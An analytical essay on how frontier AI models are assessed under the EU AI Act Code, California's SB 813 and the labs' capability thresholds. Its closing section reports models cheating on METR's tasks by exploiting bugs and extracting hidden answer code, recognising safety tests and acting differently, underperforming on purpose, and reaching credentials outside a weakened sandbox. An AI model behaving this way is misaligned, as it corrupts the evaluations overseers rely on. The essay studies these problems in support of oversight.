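The best argument for accepting such models is that a new model adds little danger if attackers can already use an equally capable one. But this doesn't show that either model is safe. The argument also fails if the developer withdraws the older model, because attackers would then gain something from the new one. The Code doesn't require a reference model to still be on sale.

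Today's leading models are far more capable than those of mid-2025, so they don't qualify for this exemption. It may matter more for the many less capable models. The chairs assumed that the extra duties would apply to between 5 and 15 developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, comparing each new model with an older one may be a sensible way to avoid hundreds of full assessments.

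The benchmarks are a bigger weakness, because the Code requires them to measure ability, and ability scores are a poor guide to how a model will behave. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B had similar ability scores but very different safety scores on AgentHarm. The developer's own evaluations should detect such a difference, and the new model may then no longer qualify. But the condition covers only known differences, and the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might have found one the developer missed.

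As in a rule-out evaluation, a low score for the new model is reassuring. A developer may have spent months learning to get the best performance out of A and only a week on B, which would make B look less capable than it is. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities, including methods that reduce the risk of a model deliberately underperforming. Requiring developers to spend similar effort on both models would also help.

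### Can small increases add up?

A series of "minor increases" in dangerous ability could add up, much like small losses along a chain of predicates under the FDA's 510(k) route. Suppose a developer treats one extra point on a biology test as minor. If each model could serve as the reference for the next, the tenth model after model A could score ten points higher than A without any outside testing. Requiring the developer to compare every model with A would limit that untested increase to one point.

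The Code seems to require the second arrangement, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment itself. A model with exemptions, such as B, probably doesn't meet that requirement, because if B's reference loses its status, the developer may have to complete the "previously exempted" parts of the full assessment. A developer might argue that B did complete it, since the Code requires outside evaluation only for models that aren't similarly safe. The AI Office could remove the doubt with a sentence of guidance.

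Even without chains, a developer can pick the most favourable of its assessed models for each risk. Several new models could also match A on the benchmarks but differ from it, and from one another, in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

Outsiders will find it hard to see how developers use the rule. Developers must justify each use to the AI Office, but they don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), new general-purpose models have had to comply with the AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers started a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. An older model can therefore serve as a safe reference before its developer has had to bring it into line with the Act.

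### When an update counts as a new product

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider has to assess such a system before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

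This definition is somewhat circular if the purpose stays the same, because a provider may have to test the changed system to find out whether it needs a new assessment. A provider that doesn't want to find out could assume that compliance is unaffected.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the FDA must authorise each plan, while many providers of high-risk AI systems may carry out the EU assessment themselves. The EU has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, so these rules have had little testing in practice.

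Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model somebody else developed takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company could use up to 10²⁵ on its changes without becoming responsible for a new model.

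Computing power is fairly easy to count but a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed. Qi and colleagues needed only ten training examples to remove most of a model's refusals. A computing threshold low enough to cover such a change would also cover almost every business that fine-tunes a model for its own customers. A study from the Commission's Joint Research Centre considered judging modified models by changes in their behaviour instead. Behaviour is more relevant to safety, but someone would have to choose which behaviours to test and how much change to allow.

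The Code already applies something like a behavioural rule to the original developer. A developer that has signed the Code must update its assessment if changes to the model seriously undermine its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power for each answer. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the updated assessment before release. Training on the same ten examples could therefore require a full assessment if the original developer does it, but not if a customer does.

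### SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States.

Under the enacted text of *SB 813*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", which can be companies, nonprofits or academic institutions with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, so the first designations may be more than a year away. Applicants must list the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The organizations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result.

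The law covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For example, another California law requires large developers to publish and implement a framework for their most advanced models. An auditor could check whether a developer has the staff and procedures to carry out its framework, without finding out how its newest model behaves.

This approach has some merit because a company's procedures usually change less often than its models. But buyers could treat an audit of the procedures as evidence that every model made under them is safe, which would be a very broad class claim.

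No company has to hire a verifier, and the law has no rule about what happens to an audit when a model changes. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." The clause refers to whether the audit took place, not to its result, so a court would presumably have to examine the findings itself.

#### What the drafts would have done

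Early drafts of SB 813 gave the verifiers much more power. Under the first, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate would have protected developers from liability for injuries and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. In May 2025, a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care replaced this defence, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). An injured person could still win, but would have to bring evidence against the presumption.

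| | March 2025 draft | May 2025 draft | Law of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates verifiers | Attorney General | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency |
| What verifiers examine | the developer's care and the model's compliance | the developer's care and the model's compliance | internal controls needed to comply with state law |
| Rule for updated models | each verifier sets thresholds for renewed certification | each verifier sets thresholds for renewed certification | none |
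| Effect in court | defence against liability | presumption of reasonable care | relevant evidence |

In both 2025 drafts, the legal protection applied only if the model held a certificate at the time of the injury. The outcome of a lawsuit could therefore have depended on whether an update had ended the certificate. Without that protection, lawmakers had less reason to decide when a certificate should lapse.

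The committee's analysis argued that immunity makes companies less careful and leaves injured people to bear the cost. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and believed that only a handful of organisations were qualified. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which often take opposite sides on liability bills, both opposed the draft.

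The bill stalled that year. In Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman promised a new version with a different type of legal protection.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how California lawmakers changed the bill. One draft required each verifier to define an acceptable level of risk, set measurable targets, monitor risks from fine-tuning and be able to revoke a certificate. A later draft, described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, still allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard". Another draft defined an audit as a check on whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final amendments replaced this with a check on internal controls.

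Lawmakers also removed a duty to report the combined results of certifications. Verifiers will report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found. Researchers will therefore struggle to learn from these reports whether companies with good audits later have fewer incidents.

#### Other states and Congress

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. A fixed schedule keeps audits from getting very old, but a developer that releases a model every three months would release about four between audits. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts Illinois and New York among the states that have followed California's approach to frontier AI.

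Lawmakers elsewhere are still considering private verifiers. In a 2026 act, the Virginia General Assembly asked a legislative commission to study the idea, including whether licensing is feasible, and to report by 1 November 2026. A draft federal bill published in June, the Great American AI Act, also names independent verification organizations, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

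### The argument over private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out the idea behind these verifiers in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would turn the government's goals into technical requirements and compete to find better methods. The government would assess each regulator before licensing it and keep measuring the results.

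This division of work is appealing because legislators can say which outcomes are unacceptable but can't rewrite technical rules every few months. Governments also struggle to hire the necessary experts. The chairs of the EU Code supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that its usual recruitment methods would lead many of the best candidates to work elsewhere.

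Fathom proposes a voluntary version, in which companies would undergo verification to gain more legal certainty and a signal that customers trust.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that recent hacking incidents at AI companies make outside verification more urgent. The public knows about the incidents only because the companies disclosed them, and no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. This is a strong argument for outside access, but SB 813 doesn't provide that access because a developer can decline to hire a verifier.

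In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares the proposed verifiers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency wouldn't give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval, as AI verifiers would. But a strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

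Developers could benefit from shopping around even if every verifier were honest, because each extra audit gives them another chance to pass by luck. SB 813 doesn't require developers to disclose the audits they fail.

Assigning verifiers at random would prevent this. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition meant to make verifiers improve. That may be too pessimistic, because the Gujarat experiment combined random assignment with higher pay for accurate auditors, so auditors could still gain by doing better work. The harder problem is deciding which AI verifier was accurate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

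The credit-rating comparison is a weaker objection to the final version of SB 813 than to the 2025 drafts. Under the drafts, a certificate would have protected a developer in court, which would have given developers a strong reason to seek a lenient verifier. An audit under the final law is worth much less to them, so they have less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to pay for an audit at all.

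AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* suggests compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudged a developer's risks would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to investigate carefully. But its losses would stop at the policy limit, so it would have little financial reason to care whether a disaster barely exhausted the policy or did a hundred times more damage.

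## Capability thresholds at the frontier laboratories

Developers of the most advanced language models write their own rules for when a model needs more than ordinary safeguards. Anthropic's rules are called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. All three contain capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities. The company commits to stronger protection if a model reaches one. California's SB 53 (separate from SB 813) gives these documents some legal force. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework.

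### The rule-out argument

A company that wants to show that a model is below a threshold usually argues in five steps:

1. It names the dangerous capability. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology concerns models that give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats.
2. It chooses a proxy test, since it can't ask novices to make weapons. The proxy might be a quiz on laboratory methods.
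3. It tries to draw out the model's best performance, for example by using a version that doesn't refuse and giving it tools and plenty of computing power.
4. It sets a cut-off some distance below the level that would worry it. This margin allows for whatever the testers missed and for progress before the next test.
5. If the model scores below the cut-off, the company releases it with ordinary safeguards.

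A low score on a proxy is reassuring only if a dangerous model would have to do well on it. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the intuition that an AI that fails a biology quiz could hardly help create a bioweapon. But a model could do well on the quiz and still be little help at a laboratory bench, so a high score removes the reassurance without showing that the model is dangerous.

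The third step fails most easily, because weak testing also produces a low score. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of simulated cyber-attacks in which models could use 10 million or 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The higher limit improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If a company had stopped at 10 million, its score would have reflected the token limit as much as the model's ability.

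Outside testers often have even less to work with. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these testers often see only a model's outputs, not its internal workings. Apollo, a testing organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

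Companies sometimes also extend the result to a stronger product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computing power in parallel. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computing power could matter. Cyber-attack capability is an obvious candidate for separate testing because scores there depend heavily on computing power.

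### From ruling out to precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 although it couldn't show that the model was sufficiently far below its capability threshold for biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards in that case, as well as when a model reached the threshold. The company had released all its earlier models under only the second of its AI Safety Levels, which covers refusing dangerous requests and preventing opportunistic theft of the model. It released Opus 4 under the third, which is designed to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

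Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3 protections. In a statement reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the company said that clearly ruling out the risk was not possible "in the way it was for every previous model". It could still rule out the risk for Claude Sonnet 4. The new safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started work on them when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet need them, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes.

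One reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, struggled to distinguish a model that has reached the third level from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Both get the same safeguards, but "treated as" means only that the tests couldn't settle whether the model had reached that level.

Later tests were also inconclusive. Anthropic ran trials in which people wrote laboratory plans with and without a model's help. Plans written with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without help, and plans written with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just below the 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning signal. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. As Anterola and colleagues point out, these were small trials reported without margins of error, so the differences may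 be noise.

OpenAI took the same precautionary approach. In 2025 it treated GPT-5 as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. It first treated a model as High for cyber-attacks with GPT-5.3-Codex (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, February 2026). In May 2026 it extended the label to its Instant series in both areas (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). By July it was applying the label to all three models in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient, so buyers can no longer use the High rating to tell OpenAI's flagship from its budget model.

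The rule-out argument then moved up a level, to showing that a model wasn't "Critical". A model is Critical for cyber-attacks if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it couldn't rule this out for GPT-6 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that cyber rating, about seven months after it first rated one High.

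OpenAI released Astra anyway, starting on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The case for releasing it therefore depends on how well those limits and the model's other safeguards work, which a test of the model's abilities can't measure. Around the beginning of 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Transformer that arguments that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities would fail within a year. His forecast was roughly right for biology and about half a year too early for the highest cyber threshold.

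### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, it had promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The rewrite also removed cyber-attacks from the list of threshold categories. The previous policy had described the danger but had not settled the threshold or the required safeguards. Anthropic kept testing for cyber abilities, but the new policy did not require it to act on the results.

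Anthropic kept its thresholds for biology, but by April 2026 it no longer specified which test results would show that a model had crossed one. It asks instead for "a compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly increase the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. Outsiders learn how Anthropic applied this standard by reading the report on a finished model.

### Two models, one cyber threshold

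Two releases in April 2026 show how much the wording of a policy can matter. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Both models could sometimes complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network that AISI uses as a test. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours.

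Published completion counts for the two models differ.

| When published | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The April figure for Mythos comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the one for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's system card. The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for which AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos was substantially ahead by comparing its 6 completions in May with GPT-5.5's 2 in April. It is fairer to compare results from the same month, which were 3 against 2 in April and 6 against 3 in May. If two equally capable models had nine completions between them, their totals would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The newer Mythos also completed a second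 simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of a lead because no model had completed it before.

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a programme that gives vetted users more access. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it required nothing for Mythos. Yet Anthropic was more cautious in practice. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic called Mythos too powerful for general release. A voluntary restriction may protect people as well as a required one, but Anthropic could have lifted its restriction at any time without breaking its own rules.

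Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that would have covered both companies. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if its completion rate on The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens, were distinguishable from zero. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, they require the lower limit of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. This adds no protection, because that limit is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once. A model that completes 1% of its attempts would trigger the rule in about 10% of ten-run tests and 63% of hundred-run tests. The chance of triggering the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of runs, which Anterola and colleagues do want testers to fix in advance.

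A result of 0 out of 10 also rules out little, because ten failures only put the 95% upper limit on the completion rate at 26%. Anterola and colleagues nonetheless list several models with that result as completing less than 5% of attempts. One of them was GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had already treated as High in February. The proposed minimum would therefore have flagged the model later than OpenAI's policy, one of the policies it is meant to support.

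### Putting a figure on harm

Anterola and colleagues would prefer to base thresholds for misuse on expected harm. For each type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that one succeeds and h the average harm from a success. They estimate how much AI adds to each type, then add up the results. A further factor reflects who can use the model. It is 1 for a service open to the public and 2 for a model that anyone can download and alter.

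For ransomware attacks on large companies, one estimate assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cause $4 million of damage each, for a total of $100 billion. If the public could use a model like Mythos, it assumes 5,000 extra attempts with a 60% success rate, which would add 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion. Across ten types of attack, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. Filtering the model's answers would reduce this to $39.3 billion, and restricting access to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.32 billion.

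They compare these totals with $1 billion, the property damage from a single incident that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. To get below that figure, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service allows. This is a useful way to state what safeguards have to achieve, and it shows that the same model can be acceptable under one form of release but not another.

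The figures are very uncertain, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. The starting estimate of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose the numbers for the ten types of attack to add up to it. The factors for different kinds of release are their unsourced assumptions. They ignore the help that AI gives defenders and compare a yearly total with a legal limit for one incident. Their two estimates of the chance of completing a whole network attack are 60%, from AISI's test, and 8.4%, from multiplying the chances for each stage, and they can't explain the gap.

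Using the formula to set a capability threshold raises a further problem. A model that never completed The Last Ones would still add an estimated $49.9 billion in harm a year, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other simple attacks. That is about fifty times the $1 billion reference, so the formula would have required action well before either April release. Anterola and colleagues say their proposed minimum doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

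They don't propose a working threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide a record for estimating N, P or h, and no existing test is unsaturated, independently validated and broad enough to cover every stage of an attack.

### How a margin expires

A margin below a threshold shrinks as new models improve. Testers often express a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that it completes with a given reliability. If the horizon doubles every d months, the time until it reaches a threshold is

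d × log₂(threshold / measured horizon).

Suppose a tested model handles 8-hour tasks and the company has set its threshold at 32 hours, which is two doublings away. If the length of task that new models can handle doubles every four months, they will reach the threshold in eight months.

AISI calculated the four-month figure from results by METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons on software tasks. At 80% reliability, the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.2 months without Mythos and 4 months with it. Other estimates differ considerably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though at 50% reliability and before a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

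| Estimate | Doubling time | Time from 8 to 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 16 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
| AISI, software tasks, including Mythos | 4 months | 8 months |
| METR, software tasks, January 2026 | 89 days | just under 6 months |

AISI nearly halved its cyber estimate in three months, and then Mythos and GPT-5.5 exceeded the new trend too. AISI doesn't know whether this was the start of a faster trend or a single jump. The estimates are based on few models, although leaving out any one of them would have kept the February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

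A company must choose a date for its next test before this dispute ends, so it should probably plan for the shortest credible doubling time. It should also allow for error in the starting point. If better tools would have let the tested model handle 16-hour tasks, the margin was only one doubling, or four months. On the four-month trend, the horizon grows 2.8-fold in the six months between the updates that the EU's Code requires.

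The margin for a model already on sale can shrink as well, because users find better tools and spend more on computing. A new version can appear under the old name, as happened with Mythos, when AISI received a stronger version within about a month of its first report.

### Tests that run out of range

No one could reliably check today whether a model reaches the 32-hour threshold in this example. The longest task in AISI's set of cyber tests takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI imposes that limit partly because recent models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

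METR is also short of long tasks. In May 2026, it said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to find out how long they take a human. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

Knowledge tests became too easy earlier. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard for AI, came out in 2023, and Transformer reports that models reached human level within a year. LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview was correcting errors in laboratory instructions with 75% accuracy, close to the 79% scored by human experts who could search the internet. Anthropic used GPQA to assess biological risk, and OpenAI used both tests.

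When scores approach the maximum, a test can't separate a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. The obvious remedy is a harder test, and OpenAI has already replaced its standard tests for forbidden content and its main jailbreak test. AISI expects its simulated networks to stop distinguishing between the best models because nobody defends them, and it is building new ones with active defences. These should also better reflect real attacks. Without defenders who might notice an intruder, even 10 out of 10 on the present networks wouldn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

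### Judgement or fixed lines

Because benchmarks saturate, the laboratories can fairly argue for using judgement. If a company had tied its safeguards to a GPQA score in 2023, every serious model would soon have crossed the threshold, whether or not it was dangerous. The wording of a threshold can also go out of date. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic writes that its higher biological threshold, for help with novel weapons, would already cover Opus 4.7 and "many models already" available if read literally. Anthropic rejects that reading because it doesn't match the risks the policy is about, and expects to revise the text.

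The laboratories also say, correctly, that restraint by one company achieves little unless others match it. This is a better argument for common thresholds than for letting each company interpret its own.

Critics reply that judgement leaves outsiders with nothing to check. Anthropic may well be right about Opus 4.7, but a company that wanted to avoid an expensive safeguard could use the same argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies, as they stood before Anthropic's rewrite, on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions such as pausing development. Some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a published reason, so readers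 couldn't tell whether the changes were sensible. The scoring also involved judgement, and low scores may be normal in such a young field.

A company could keep its discretion and still give outsiders something to check. Before testing, it could publish the test, the computing budget, the number of runs and the result that would trigger safeguards. It could overrule the result, but would have to explain why in public.

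Outsiders can measure progress against a numerical threshold, as Anterola and colleagues do for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met when AI doubles the rate of progress, and OpenAI's when a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anterola and colleagues combine these into a rate five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They measure the rate with Anthropic's own index of its models' abilities, which rose from 145 to 161 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos, or 43.6 points a year. This is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year.

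Mythos is well short of the proposed threshold, but the pace of progress is above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. This doesn't mean Anthropic crossed its own threshold, because it defines a doubling as two years' progress in one and requires that the doubling be plausibly due to automation. Critics can still identify which part of the claim they dispute.

SB 53 gives developers little reason to be this specific, because it penalises them for violating their own frameworks and vague commitments are harder to violate.

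## Models that recognise or exploit the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of the longest software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. Its estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

### Three scores for one model

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR estimates the model's 50% time horizon from its success rates on these tasks.

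An attempt counts as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. A year earlier, an AI reviewer had found many cases of cheating in GPT-5's reasoning, as METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes. METR would have counted any cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it missed as honest success.

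| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | |

Each rule for scoring cheated attempts assumes something about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, fails six and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts the cheated attempts as failures, 50% if the tester discards them and 70% if the tester counts them as successes. Discarding them assumes that the model would have solved half of those eight tasks, as it did with the other twelve. The resulting 50% is too high if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve honestly.

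METR considers none of its three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the interval is very wide. The highest figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so another tester might get different results from the same model.

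If a developer had set a capability threshold at 32 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. The same is true of any threshold between 11.3 and 71 hours. For a threshold between 71 and 270 hours, the model would be above it only if the cheats were counted as successes. If time horizons double every four months, the lowest and highest estimates are about 18 months of progress apart. Even under the usual rule, the model's time horizon might exceed 32 hours, because the interval extends to 40.

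Counting cheats as failures makes sense when a model needs a high score to be certified, because the model gets no credit for cheating. It is the less cautious choice when the evaluation is meant to rule out a capability, because every cheat makes the model look less capable. A careful tester would close the loophole and repeat the task. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

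### How testers measure evaluation awareness

A model can also distort a result without cheating on the task if it recognises the test and behaves differently, as Volkswagen's cars did. Evaluation awareness means only that the model recognises the test. A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it does in ordinary use.

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. The question may itself make the model suspect a test, and its answer may be false. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, mention a model that answered incorrectly when asked whether a question was part of its developers' oversight.

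Testers can also read the model's reasoning. In a September 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI noticed that OpenAI's o3 occasionally wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also found that during capability training, which came before any safety training and included no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests on which o3 wrote such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

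A third method is to record the network's internal activity on test prompts and on ordinary ones, and search for a pattern that separates the two. Researchers can then apply this pattern, called a probe, to new prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared internal and written signs of awareness in six open-weight models from four families and found that the two can differ, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. However, probes might respond to the typical style of test questions rather than to the model's recognition of a test.

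The newest rates come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which uses the internal method and is discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator examines the model's internal activity in each test conversation, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

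Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, across six OpenAI models, 57.0% to 83.7% of attempts at one safety test contained a written remark about being tested. In comparable real use the range was 4.6% to 23.5%, so models also sometimes mistake real work for a test. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, which count only awareness that affected a choice. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability to recognise tests in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

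### What recognition can do to a score

Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test items and behaves perfectly on them, but fails at rate f on the rest. The measured failure rate is

(1 − a) × f.

If a model recognises 90% of the test items and passes all of them, but fails 1% of the rest, its measured failure rate is 0.1%. This is a tenth of the true rate, provided that the model never mistakes real use for a test. To correct for this, a tester would have to multiply the measured rate by 1/(1 − a), where a is the share of items the model recognises. This factor is 2 when a is 50%, 10 at 90% and 20 at 95%, so a small error in a matters more when a is high.

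Test recognition also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If a model passes all 1,000 items but recognises 900 of them, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, instead of the 0.3% it would give for 1,000 items.

The formula can also help check whether an improvement is real. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that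 it was being tested.

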